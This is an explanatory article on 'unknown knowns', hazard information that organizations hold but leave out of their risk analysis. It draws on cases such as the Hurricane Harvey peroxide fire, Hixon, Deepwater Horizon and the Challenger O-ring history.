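# Unknown knowns: hazard knowledge that organizations hold but leave out of their risk analysis

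## What an unknown known is

An unknown known is information about a danger that someone in or near an organization had before an accident but that the organization's risk analysis left out. For example, an inspector may have measured the problem, or an insurer may have written to warn of it, while the people who decided to go ahead worked from documents that did not mention it. Safety researchers took up the phrase in the 2010s, mostly in work on oil platforms and chemical plants, to distinguish these accidents from ones nobody could have foreseen. Research and generous safety margins can help against dangers nobody has identified, but when somebody already knows of a danger, the organization can find out by asking. Companies that develop artificial intelligence may now have the same problem, since their staff and users may hold warnings that the people approving a release never see.

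### Hazards, analyses, logs and safety cases

A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. In a warehouse for organic peroxides, chemicals that stay stable only while cold, the hazard is the loss of refrigeration, after which the peroxides warm up, decompose and catch fire. Before the warehouse opens, engineers work out how the cooling might fail, judge how likely and how bad each failure would be, and choose controls such as a back-up generator. The *risk analysis* (or just "the analysis") is everything the decision to open is based on, which here means the engineers' documents and the formal judgments that managers draw from them.

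The *hazard log* is the running list of identified hazards, each with its assessment, controls and status. One entry might be "loss of refrigeration; fire and smoke; back-up generator; open until generator passes load test". A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The warehouse's safety case might argue that the peroxides will stay cold because the cooling will never stop for long, since a generator takes over if the mains fails and test records show that the generator starts. If the generator stands on low ground in a flood plain and nobody has recorded that in the log, the argument will still look sound, even though a serious flood would stop the cooling and cause a fire.

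*Thinking the unthinkable* (Krausmann and Necci, 2021), a study of industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards, describes a case from Texas in August 2017. Floodwater from Hurricane Harvey knocked out both the main power and the back-up generators at a plant storing organic peroxides. Staff moved the chemicals into refrigerated trailers but could not get the trailers out of the water, and the chemicals eventually ignited. Two hundred residents had to leave their homes and 21 people went to hospital. The plant was in a designated flood zone, there was information about worse flooding in 1994 and 2015, and the company's own insurer had warned that the plant was at risk. The company had nevertheless not considered flooding of its power and cooling systems a credible risk, and afterwards it called the fire an act of God.

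### The four-way table

Engineers used the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" in the 1950s, according to Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde's *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*. The terms became famous in February 2002, when a reporter asked US defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld answered that there are things we know we know, things we know we do not know, and things we do not know we do not know.

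That makes three combinations out of a possible four. The psychologist Michael Smithson, in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, gives the complete two-by-two table, which condenses a view of ignorance that the philosopher Ann Kerwin set out in *None too solid* (1993). Filled in for the peroxide warehouse, it looks like this:

| | Knowledge exists | Knowledge is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The analysts are aware of this | Known known: peroxides need refrigeration | Known unknown: how long the next power cut will last |
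| The analysts are unaware of this | Unknown known: the insurer's flood warning, if it never reached them | Unknown unknown: a reaction that no chemist has yet observed |

The lower left cell makes more sense for an organization than for a single person. It is hard to see how one person could fail to know what they know, but in an organization one person can hold a warning while another keeps the hazard log. Smithson insists that any statement about ignorance has to keep track of who is making it and about whom. Writing about unknown unknowns, he separates the person who lacks the knowledge, the person whose gap it is, and the person making the claim. The roles are similar for an unknown known. Analysts lack the information, a holder has it, and a claimant, very often an investigator after the accident, points this out. A team therefore cannot list its own current unknown knowns, because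 writing one down makes it known to the team. It can still suspect that the night shift has noticed things the log does not contain.

### Rival meanings

The sense most useful for safety comes from Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger. Aven's subject was the "black swan", Nassim Taleb's name for an event that lies outside normal expectations, has extreme effects, and looks explainable once it has happened. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, treats surprise as relative to somebody's knowledge and beliefs, and so arrives at three types:

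- unknown unknowns;
- unknown knowns, where "we do not have the knowledge but others do";
- events that the analysts know about but judge so improbable that they do not believe they will occur.

The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a handbook to which Aven was a key contributor, explains the types with a man called John, who drinks every day from a water container and one day swallows poison. If the container's analysts overlooked a liquid that other specialists knew about, the poisoning is an unknown known. If they listed the liquid but excluded it on physical grounds, and the real conditions differed from the ones they assumed, it is a surprise of the improbable type. If the poison was new to all of science, it is an unknown unknown. The handbook defines unknown knowns more loosely than Aven's own article does, since it includes events that others knew about and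 "we" left out merely because nobody consciously assessed them.

Process-safety engineers, who work on fires, explosions and toxic releases at chemical plants, use the term more narrowly. *There is no such thing as a black swan process incident*, by Amyotte, Margeson and colleagues, adopts earlier writers' scheme, in which unknown knowns are events that have already occurred but that nobody remembers, for instance because a company has lost its corporate memory. A warning about something that has never happened would not qualify. The scheme puts scenarios that analysts have dismissed as unrealistic among the unknown unknowns, whereas Aven treats them as known events and gives them their own type.

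For Kerwin, the things we do not know we know are *tacit knowing*, such as the skill of an operator who can hear that a pump is about to fail but could not tell a trainee how. She lists error (things we think we know but do not) and denial (things too painful to know) as separate kinds of ignorance, but other writers have called both of these "unknown knowns". The philosopher Slavoj Žižek, drawing on psychoanalysis, uses the term for beliefs and practices that people disavow. The anthropologist Geissler uses it similarly in *Public secrets in public health* (2013), a study of a large medical research site in Africa where everyone could see the material inequalities between the participants but hardly anyone acknowledged them in public speech or scientific texts.

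Rumsfeld himself once used the term for mistaken beliefs. Motherboard's *The Epistomologist from Hell* quotes a text of his, headed "unknown knowns", that defines them as "things that you think you know that it turns out you did not". Late in *The Unknown Known*, Errol Morris's 2013 documentary about him, Rumsfeld gave the opposite definition: things that you know without knowing that you know them. When Morris showed him the earlier wording, he suggested that it had been wrong.

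The same accident can be classified differently under these definitions. In December 2005 a cloud of petrol vapour exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. According to Amyotte and colleagues, the belief that cold petrol vapour could not explode in the open air played a key role, although the safety writer Trevor Kletz could point to similar explosions in Newark in 1983, at St Herblain in France in 1991, and in Italy in 1995. Buncefield is an unknown known by Aven's definition because others had the knowledge, and by the process-safety definition because similar explosions had happened before. Kerwin would have to call it error. Smithson counts such "false convictions" as unknown *unknowns*. By Rumsfeld's first explanation, Buncefield is an unknown known only because the belief was false, so it would have been one even if no such cloud had exploded before.

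The definition matters because the label "black swan" can serve as an excuse. Krausmann and Necci report that after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the chief executive of Exxon accused BP of doing the industry a disservice by suggesting that the disaster was *not* a black swan and had implications for other companies. Amyotte and colleagues found that two specialists, Murphy and Conner, classed the blowout as a black swan in 2012 and took the opposite view in 2013. In *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, Haugen and Vinnem (2015) reply to Aven that the term should cover only unknown unknowns, since the wider definition is counterproductive for managing risk. Krausmann and Necci agree, because calling a failure to pass on knowledge a black swan makes it sound inevitable. The dispute is about the term, and neither side denies that accidents happen in which others had the knowledge.

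### Three conditions

A definition that an investigator can apply keeps Aven's core and adds some limits. Information is an unknown known when

1. someone within the analysts' reach held it before the loss,
2. it bore on an identifiable hazard, and
3. the analysis omitted it, or recorded it in a form that hid its importance.

The definition uses "information" because "knowledge" usually implies justification, which warnings often lack before an accident. Philosophers usually reserve "knowledge" for true and justified belief, and the Norwegian handbook drops the reference to truth but still requires justification. Requiring it here would exclude many of the cases worth studying. The second condition excludes general pessimism, such as "Something will go wrong here one day", which is nearly always true but gives an analyst nothing to enter in a log.

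Under the third condition, information can be absent from the analysis in more than one way. In the simplest case, the warning stayed in a letter or in a mechanic's memory and never entered the analysis.

Hazard knowledge can also be recorded under the wrong category. If the warehouse generator gets wet in an ordinary storm and someone logs this as a repair job, the company has a record of it, but nobody who reviews fire hazards will see it. A related confusion played a key role in the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, where, as Amyotte and colleagues note, people judged the safety of the process by indicators of occupational safety. These indicators count things like falls and cuts, so a plant can score well on them while its pressure vessels are dangerous.

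An organization may also record the information correctly and then waive the requirement or close the entry. The hazard is still in the log, but its status implies that it no longer needs attention. NASA, for example, waived a launch constraint on the booster seals for flight after flight before it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of these happened. At the Texas plant, people may never have discussed the flooding of the generators, or someone may have raised it and lost the argument.

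### How far reach extends

Krausmann and Necci raise the most serious objection to the concept. Almost everything is known to someone, so "others know" is not enough to limit the category. They argue that using it requires an objective threshold for which knowledge counts as available. Without one, the category is entirely subjective, which opens loopholes in safety management and causes trouble in court.

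An accident at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, helps to show where a limit might go. On August 6, 2012, a pipe that sulfidation corrosion had thinned broke open and released a cloud of flammable vapour over nineteen employees. The cloud caught fire just over two minutes after the rupture. All nineteen escaped, narrowly avoiding serious injury. In the following weeks about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment. Amyotte and colleagues list the warnings that existed beforehand, and they lie at increasing distances from the people responsible for the pipe:

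- results of earlier corrosion inspections at the same refinery;
- incidents of the same corrosion at other Chevron refineries, including El Segundo;
- a corrosion failure and fire at a competitor's refinery, BP's Cherry Point;
- a 2006 safety bulletin from the US Chemical Safety Board with information on the corrosion of carbon steel.

The first was in the refinery's own files, and the last was publicly available. An analyst could have obtained any of them without luck or exceptional ability. This suggests treating information as within reach if a competent analyst in that industry, at that date, would have found it through usual steps such as reading the site's records, asking the people who run and maintain the equipment, reading what insurers and regulators send, and searching the accident reports and technical literature on the hazard. The standard has to be the industry's usual practice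 rather than the particular organization's, because otherwise a company could reduce what counts as within its reach by never asking anyone.

This standard is still not the objective threshold that Krausmann and Necci want, because it makes "unknown known" partly a judgment about what analysts ought to have done, and two fair-minded investigators may disagree about that. Courts accept a similar standard when they decide whether a professional was negligent. The standard does require the investigator to name the step that would have turned up the information.

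### Hard cases

Suppose an engineer distrusts a valve that has passed all its tests but cannot say much about why. Faulkner and colleagues count a belief as knowledge if it is approximately true and reasonably well justified *for the context*, so a correct hunch with no justification remains an "unknown", even to the engineer who has it. They add that the standard depends on the situation. A watch that runs three minutes slow is accurate enough for most purposes but not for escaping a time bomb, and weaker justification may be enough when a decision cannot wait. Under the three conditions, the engineer's hunch qualifies as long as it is about a hazard. An experienced person's distrust of the valve is itself information and can be logged, marked as untested. A mere feeling that the project is going badly does not meet the second condition.

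Measurements that nobody has examined are harder to classify. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association notes that log data at Deepwater Horizon showed fluid from the rock entering the well, but that nobody identified it. Amyotte and colleagues adopt the view that information becomes knowledge only once people interpret it, which would mean that nobody knew about the fluid. But somebody held the data, and reading it took only the ordinary skill of the trade, so it seems right to count it as an unknown known. A hazard that only some future statistical method could reveal in old files is closer to an unknown unknown, because nobody has discovered it yet.

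Whether an unread paper counts as an unknown known depends largely on who failed to read it. Amyotte and colleagues discuss explosions of combustible dust, which nearly always spread slower than sound. A quick internet search confirms this and suggests that industry need not consider detonations, which are supersonic and far more violent. A more thorough search turns up laboratory work in which fine, dry, reactive dust did detonate in a long enough channel, so a detonation is credible in a long coal-mine gallery. The operator of such a mine has every reason to search thoroughly and could be expected to find the paper, but a workshop with one small dust collector probably could not.

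A competitor's accident counts as known once an analyst could have learned of it, as Richmond's analysts could have learned of the Cherry Point fire. A fire that a rival had kept secret would not count, even if many of the rival's employees remembered it.

Last, a hazard that an organization has analysed and knowingly accepted is not an unknown known. Suppose the directors of the warehouse read that an extreme flood would submerge the generator, consider the cost of raising it, and decide to accept the risk. If the flood comes, that may be called a bad decision, but they made it knowing about the hazard. On paper, an accepted hazard can look exactly like an entry that someone has waived or closed. The difference is whether the people who accepted it had the information, without its seriousness being played down. If the directors signed under "flooding: low, closed" and had never heard of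 the insurer's warning, they did not accept the risk they were actually running.

### Unknown unknowns and improbable events

Roulette illustrates how an unknown known differs from similar kinds of surprise. American wheels have a pocket marked 00 that European wheels lack. Faulkner and colleagues imagine a player who has only seen European wheels, sits down at an American one, and never thinks of 00. Another player knows both kinds but wrongly believes that this wheel is European, and so thinks of 00 and rules it out. The croupier knows which wheel it is, and either player could have asked, so 00 is an unknown known for the first player. If a flaw in the wheel had made possible an outcome that nobody in the casino had thought of, that outcome would have been an unknown unknown.

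An unknown unknown can also become an unknown known over time. According to the Norwegian handbook, experts accepted until about 1960 that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this, but they used too little gas, and later trials with larger quantities showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open. For an analyst in 1955, such an explosion was an unknown unknown. By the time of Buncefield, half a century later, people who held much the same belief about petrol vapour had failed to find out what others had learned.

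True unknown unknowns appear to be rare in the process industries. Krausmann and Necci cite a review of 68 incidents, all of which involved some lapse from established safety practice, and another of 50 events over 25 years that found no black swans. But the reviewers knew how each event had ended, which makes warnings easier to see. A lapse from established practice also doesn't necessarily mean that the analysis was missing information, because people sometimes break rules whose reasons they understand.

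Unknown knowns can overlap in practice with events that analysts judged too improbable to matter, although in principle the two are opposites, because the analysis does include the improbable events. In August 2002 the river Elbe flooded a chemical plant in the Czech Republic, lifted its pressurized chlorine tanks, and tore the safety valves off a full one. More than 80 tonnes of chlorine escaped. The plant had prepared for a once-in-a-hundred-years flood, but the water rose 1.3 metres above that level. Krausmann and Necci point out that historical records showed similar floods in the area. Anyone checking the plant's flood protection would have found a flood level, a stated frequency and a margin that all seemed in order. To find the problem, they would have had to ask how far back the underlying records went.

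## Silos and scattered information

The insurer's warning in Texas was complete, and anyone at the peroxide plant who believed it could have acted on it. In other cases, the information needed to foresee an accident is split among different people. On 6 January 1968, a road transporter carrying a 120-ton electrical transformer drove onto an automatic level crossing at Hixon, in the English Midlands. The railway's engineers knew that a train would arrive 24 seconds after the warning lights began to flash, and the transporter's crew knew that they needed about a minute to cross at two miles an hour. Anyone who compared the two figures could have predicted a collision, but nobody who planned or made the journey had done so. An express train hit the transporter, and eleven people died.

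### Turner's incubation period

Hixon was one of three disasters that the British sociologist Barry Turner analysed in a 1976 article. For his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he then studied 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government had published over eleven years. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) sums up Turner's conclusion that disasters are "failures of foresight" that develop over long periods while people fail to notice the warnings.

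Turner divided a disaster into six stages. At first, people share beliefs about hazards and take precautions based on them. During the *incubation period*, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, often for years. A precipitating event, such as a train arriving, exposes what has built up, and the onset of the disaster follows at once. Rescue and salvage come next, followed by a readjustment, in which an inquiry leads people to revise their beliefs and rules. According to *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, he counted an event as part of the incubation only if people had missed or misperceived it. If they recognized a warning but responded badly, he was more inclined to call the result an accident than a disaster.

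He sorted the missed events into four groups:

- People misread events because of wrong assumptions. They hold rigid beliefs, concentrate on a "decoy" (a smaller problem that obscures a bigger one), or disregard complaints from outsiders.
- People miss events because information is hard to handle in a complicated situation. Turner included here the "strangers" on a site, such as visitors and trespassers.
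- Precautions lapse and nobody notices, because the rules are out of date or people do not know them.
- People are reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a danger as it emerges.

At Hixon the strangers were the transporter's crew, who drove past a railway sign instructing drivers of heavy loads to telephone before crossing. Choo reports that Turner found four reasons why people do not use information available to them. The information may be buried in irrelevant material, or arrive only at the moment of crisis. The recipient may treat it passively, as routine administration, or may be unable to put the pieces together.

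Turner's point about outsiders owes much to Aberfan, a Welsh village where a tip of colliery waste slid onto a school in October 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Residents and the local council had complained to the National Coal Board for years. Turner found that officials in such cases tend to assume they understand the hazard better than the people complaining. Many of the Aberfan complaints were about wet slurry, which became a decoy. Dealing with the slurry seemed to deal with the danger, but the tip stayed where it was, on top of a spring. Before the accident at the Hixon automatic crossing, the haulage company had had a close call at another one and had written to the railway, which sent a dismissive reply. Turner thought power was part of the explanation, because powerful organizations can "specify the kinds of hazard that they recognize" (quoted in *Barry Turner*).

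Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that investigations examine only systems that failed, not systems with the same characteristics that didn't. Ignored letters and scattered facts must also be common in organizations that never have a disaster, so Turner's reports can show how warnings got lost but not how much losing them raises the risk.

Choo identifies three ways organizations lose warnings. In an *epistemic blind spot*, people do not recognize a warning because it does not fit their beliefs. In *risk denial*, they register the warning but discount it. In January 1995, for example, Singapore's futures exchange wrote twice to the local arm of Barings Bank about a possible breach of exchange rules and about the firm's ability to fund its trading. Nobody at Barings investigated, and unauthorized trading losses bankrupted the bank the following month. In a *structural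 impediment*, people recognize the warning, but rules and divisions of labour leave them with incomplete information or an ineffective response. In 2003, for example, NASA engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle Columbia's wing but did not get them.

These types overlap more than Choo's examples suggest. Choo classes the attacks of September 11, 2001 as a blind spot because US intelligence officials expected an attack overseas, but the information was also split between FBI offices. In July an agent in Phoenix had written a memo about Bin Laden sending students to American flight schools, and in August the Minneapolis office detained a flight student whom it suspected of involvement in a hijacking plot. Even if officials had expected an attack in the United States, someone would still have had to bring the two offices' information together, and officials who were sure that the attack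 would come abroad might have discounted it even then.

### Structural secrecy

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *structural secrecy* for the way division of labour, hierarchy and reporting rules keep information from those who need it, even when everyone follows the rules and nobody intends to hide anything. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a one-paragraph summary of the book for hospital staff, mentions "a tendency toward secrecy within silos", which sounds like people guarding secrets. Some people do withhold information deliberately, but structural secrecy would occur even if nobody did.

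Specialists in different fields know different facts, and each group uses terms that the others only half understand. On 20 April 2010, the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired from the drilling contractor Transocean, and eleven people died. Many BP and Halliburton employees knew that the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well had been difficult to place. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that, for the most part, they had not told the rig crew, who then had to test the seal and monitor the well.

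Summaries remove detail at every level of a hierarchy. At the peroxide warehouse, a mechanic might write that the generator failed twice in damp weather and started at the third attempt. The supervisor's monthly report shortens this to "generator passed after minor faults", and the directors see a green square next to "back-up power". Nobody has lied, and directors cannot read every mechanic's notes, but the summaries have left out the damp weather, the only clue that connected the generator with flooding.

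Reporting rules often ask people to pass on only exceptions, such as a result outside the normal range or a change since the last review. These rules work only if people lower in the organization recognize an exception. On the day of the Macondo blowout, a test of the well's cement left pressure in the drill pipe that should not have been there. According to BP employees, a Transocean toolpusher (a supervisor of the drilling crew) explained it as a "bladder effect". Transocean disputes that he did, and engineers have since agreed that no such effect exists. BP's two representatives on the rig accepted the explanation and so no longer saw an anomaly to report. The Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) adds that BP could not point to any policy requiring them to call the shore about a puzzling test. Nobody asked the two senior BP engineers who were visiting the rig, one of whom replied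 with several lines of question marks when he read about the bladder effect a week later.

However, the information did reach someone able to interpret it. Judge Carl Barbier, who tried the civil case, found in 2014 that one of BP's representatives had phoned an engineer on shore about an hour before the explosion and described the readings. The engineer doubted that the test could be right but did not stop the work.

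Passing everything on would not help either. Six days before the blowout, BP's drilling managers heard in a presentation that in most past well problems the early signs had been present but "invisible in the mountain of data".

### Hidden profiles

An obvious remedy is to bring together the people who each hold part of the information and let them talk. Psychologists have tested this with a task called a *hidden profile*, in which a group can identify the best choice only if its members combine facts that each of them alone knows.

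Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first such experiment, published in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students had to choose one of three imaginary candidates for student-body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. In one version, each member also read all of B's good points but only one of B's four bad ones. Each member's sheet therefore made A look worse than B, although the four sheets together showed that A was better. Candidate A was chosen by 83 percent of the groups with full information and 18 percent of the groups with a hidden profile.

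Even when nobody hides anything, a group's discussion can concentrate on what everybody already knew, partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If *n* members know a fact and each independently has a probability *p* of mentioning it, the chance that it comes up at all is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.3, a fact that all four members of a group know has a 76 percent chance of coming up, and a fact that only one of them knows has a 30 percent chance.

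Talking more would only partly solve the problem of scattered information. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave individuals an incomplete set of facts, let them form a preference, and then showed them the complete set. Many still missed the best option because they judged the new facts in light of the preference they already had.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups mentioned far more of the shared facts than of the unshared ones, by two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with full information. Groups that brought out a larger share of their unshared facts made better decisions. Meeting in person or communicating by computer made no difference.

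The bias does not seem to be limited to students. Larson and colleagues (1996) showed different versions of a videotaped patient interview to the members of small hospital teams, each made up of a resident, an intern and a medical student. The teams raised the shared facts earlier and discussed them more. It is harder to estimate how much damage the bias does in a drilling company, because experimenters design their tasks so that the unshared facts always reverse the answer, and nobody knows how often that happens in real meetings. Colleagues who have worked together also know who is likely to know what, unlike strangers in a laboratory. On the other hand, the students were all in one discussion and had little reason to withhold anything. In a company, the person with the decisive fact may work on another continent and not know that a meeting is taking place.

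### Sedco 711 and the Deepwater Horizon

Drilling crews fill a well with heavy mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas in the rock. At certain points they have to replace the mud with seawater, which can leave the well *underbalanced*, meaning that the fluid is too light to hold back the oil and gas. A barrier such as a valve or a cement plug then has to hold them back instead. Before replacing the mud, crews therefore carry out a negative pressure test, or inflow test, in which they lower the pressure above the barrier and check that nothing flows in.

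On 23 December 2009, the crew of the Sedco 711, a Transocean rig in the North Sea, were working on a Shell-operated well. Their barrier, which OE Digital's *Sedco 711* identifies as a formation isolation valve, passed its test and then failed while the well was underbalanced. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the crew were sending the returning mud to reserve tanks, so they could not tell from the usual volume readings that the well was flowing. A mudlogger, the technician who monitors such data, reported an increase, but the driller attributed it to another cause. Mud and gas burst onto the rig. The gas did not ignite, and the crew closed the blowout preventer, the assembly of valves that can seal a well. The incident set work back about eleven days and cost more than £5 million according to the National Commission,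 or more than €5 million according to the Chemical Safety Board.

Transocean wrote down the lessons in three documents over the following months:

| Date (2010) | Document | Main content | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Slides for a conference call | "Tested barriers can fail"; be vigilant when only one barrier is left | Toolpushers in the North Sea |
| 5 April | Advisory on changes to the well control manual | Five things to work out before replacing mud; do not become complacent after a passed test | A document system open to the whole fleet, and the general manager for North America |
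| 14 April | Longer advisory | Causes, missed opportunities, mandatory actions | North Sea staff |

The advisory of 5 April was the only one intended for the Gulf of Mexico, and Transocean almost did not issue it. On 31 March the company's well operations manager there wrote to colleagues in the North Sea that he was "still on the fence" about whether the Gulf needed one, because he thought the manual might already cover the subject. They answered that Shell expected an update and would ask what other rigs working for Shell were doing. The advisory then went by e-mail to the general manager responsible for forwarding it to the Gulf rigs. He was on vacation, and neither he nor the person covering for him passed it on. Employees who had not subscribed to notifications had no way of knowing it was in the document system.

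They would have learned little from the Gulf version in any case. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, it described the near-miss only as a "well control event" and gave the new wording for the manual. It left out that the crew in the near-miss had misplaced faith in the barrier and had explained away the data, both of which were in the North Sea version. The two regions were separate business units that applied the same corporate policies in their own ways, and each wrote its own summary of the near-miss.

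Accounts differ on whether the Deepwater Horizon crew received the warning. Fox News' *Safety warning preceded Gulf rig blast* (2015) reports that the crew "was warned" weeks before the explosion, citing the 5 April advisory. Both official investigations looked for evidence that anyone on the rig had seen the advisory and found none. The Chemical Safety Board's account is more credible because it relied partly on sworn testimony and a review of both managers' e-mail accounts.

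It is less clear whether the warning would have helped. Transocean argued that the North Sea incident was irrelevant because it involved a different kind of barrier at a different phase of the work. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling called these differences "largely cosmetic". In both cases the crew replaced mud with seawater after a test they considered successful, could not properly monitor the returning volume, and found harmless explanations for the signs of inflow. Transocean also argued that the advisory merely restated good practice that the crew already knew, but the Commission's investigators found no evidence that the crew followed any of its five steps on the night of the blowout.

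The Commission gave too little weight to a difference between the two incidents. The North Sea valve passed its test and failed later, whereas Macondo's cement never held, and the crew misread a test that was showing a leak. Someone who had learned that "tested barriers can fail" would have had good reason to keep watching the gauges during the last hour, but no particular reason to doubt the test itself.

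An earlier event at Macondo suggests how much a warning could have helped. On 8 March gas or oil entered the well, and the crew failed to notice for about half an hour. Several of the same men were on duty on 20 April. After the March event, BP circulated a list of lessons, and its team leader told his representatives on the rig to "up their game". By his own account, the extra attention lasted until the negative pressure test. The general reminder thus stopped working at the stage the North Sea lesson was about, so the missing document contained what the crew most needed. But the episode also shows how quickly reminders stop working, and the *Chief Counsel's Report* supposes that the crew would probably have dismissed warnings about the cement once they believed the test had succeeded. Sending them the North Sea document would probably have changed little by itself. Training based on the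 near-miss might have helped more, and the Commission claimed only that events "may have" gone differently if the crew had been both informed of the incident and trained on its lessons.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also describes an incident in February 2009, when the crew of another Transocean rig off West Africa did not detect an inflow until gas had passed the blowout preventer. Within thirteen months, three Transocean crews working for three different oil companies had been slow to notice that a well was flowing. Investigators of the two earlier incidents had found weaknesses in planning and procedures, but neither BP nor Transocean mentioned any such weaknesses in its official investigation of the latest one. It seems that nobody read the three files together, which would have shown the pattern.

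### Does an organization know what its members know?

After an accident like this, people naturally say that the company knew. A US court once came close to making that a rule. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the law required the bank to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, and it had failed to do so. On 31 occasions a customer had withdrawn more than that by handing one teller several cheques at once, each for less than the limit. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted, and the appeals court approved the instruction. It reasoned that corporations divide knowledge among their staff, and that it does not matter whether employees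 working on one part of an operation know what the others are doing. Otherwise a company could avoid liability by keeping its employees ignorant of each other's work.

Hagemann and Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that the case does not really support this *collective knowledge doctrine*, since the bank's conduct was closer to wilful blindness, a deliberate avoidance of the facts. The tellers had, after all, seen the whole stack of cheques. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another appeals court refused to extend the doctrine to fraud against the government. The contractor had assured a nuclear regulator that it had no conflicts of interest, while other parts of the company had relationships that arguably created some. The court held that prosecutors could not add up innocent knowledge from employees who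 had never been in contact to prove that a company knowingly made a false claim.

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern, Moses and colleagues, 1995) defines a group's *distributed knowledge* as whatever follows logically from everything its members know, even if no single member knows it. At Hixon, the railway engineers and the transporter's crew had distributed knowledge that the transporter would cross too slowly to be safe, but none of them could act on it unless someone combined what the two groups knew. The doctrine treats distributed knowledge as if it were ordinary knowledge. That may be a reasonable way to discourage companies from dividing up awkward facts, but it poorly describes what anyone was able to do.

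The first condition for an unknown known, that someone within the analysts' reach held the information before the loss, is harder to apply when the information was scattered. The test of usual practice works better here too. Under that test, the pieces count if a step that competent people in the trade normally take would have brought them together. At Hixon that step was a telephone call to the signalman before crossing, and for the Deepwater Horizon it was forwarding an e-mail. Counting the pieces only if somebody had already joined them would exclude Hixon, while counting them wherever they were would include almost any accident.

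## Normalization of deviance and the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. At Macondo the crucial document never reached the rig, but the people responsible for Challenger's boosters had written down much of the danger. Three years before the launch, NASA had recorded in its list of critical parts that a leak at these joints could destroy the vehicle, and engineers inspected the joints after nearly every flight and recorded the damage. They had not established how the danger depended on temperature, though, and by 1986 many of the managers had come to regard the damage as normal. Vaughan called this acceptance of the damage *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually redefine a departure from what they expected as acceptable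 because nothing terrible has followed.

### The joint and its two seals

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster's casing was a stack of four steel segments. At the *field joints* between them, the rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap. Nobody expected hot gas to touch either ring. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually known as the Rogers Commission, gas pressure at ignition was supposed to push a layer of putty towards the rings, and the air trapped between the putty and the rings would force the first, or *primary*, ring into the gap. If the primary ring failed, the *secondary* ring would seal it instead.

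In 1977 Thiokol pressurized a casing with water to test its strength. The designers had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but the two sides bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches. Because of this *joint rotation*, a ring had to spring outwards within a fraction of a second to stay in contact with the moving metal. Thiokol did not think this would cause serious problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, recommended a redesign that October, and in January 1979 he drafted a memo calling Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". His branch chief signed it and sent it to their superior, but the Commission could find no reply. One ring manufacturer told Ray the gap was larger than any in its experience.

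In November 1980 NASA entered the joint in its Critical Items List, which covered parts whose failure could cause the loss of the crew or the vehicle. It classed the joint as 1R, with R for redundant, because there were two rings. According to the entry, nobody could verify that the second ring would work once the pressure passed about 40 percent of its maximum. After further tests, Marshall removed the R in December 1982. The new entry listed the primary ring as a single-failure point and gave the effect of a leak as "Loss of mission, vehicle and crew". NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

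NASA had recorded the hazard correctly in the new classification, but many of the people who relied on it thought it was a technicality. Glynn Lunney, a senior shuttle manager involved in the waiver, later testified that he had expected two working seals except when a joint's dimensions were at the worst end of their tolerances. The list contained no such exception. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still described the joint as 1R long after the change, and Thiokol claimed in its written case for keeping the design that the second ring would stay in place.

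### How each acceptance became the next baseline

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes a cycle of five steps that NASA and Thiokol went through again and again:

1. A signal of potential danger appears, such as damage that nobody expected.
2. Officials acknowledge the danger in a formal act, such as opening a problem report.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
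5. The shuttle flies.

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight on the shuttle's second mission, in November 1981, eroding a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was the deepest erosion found in a field joint before the accident. Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system, and nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight.

From 1984 on, people followed the whole cycle. The table below shows three rounds of it, based on the Rogers Commission's history. *Blow-by* is gas that gets past an O-ring before the ring seals. The *nozzle joints*, at the rear of each booster, also had O-rings.

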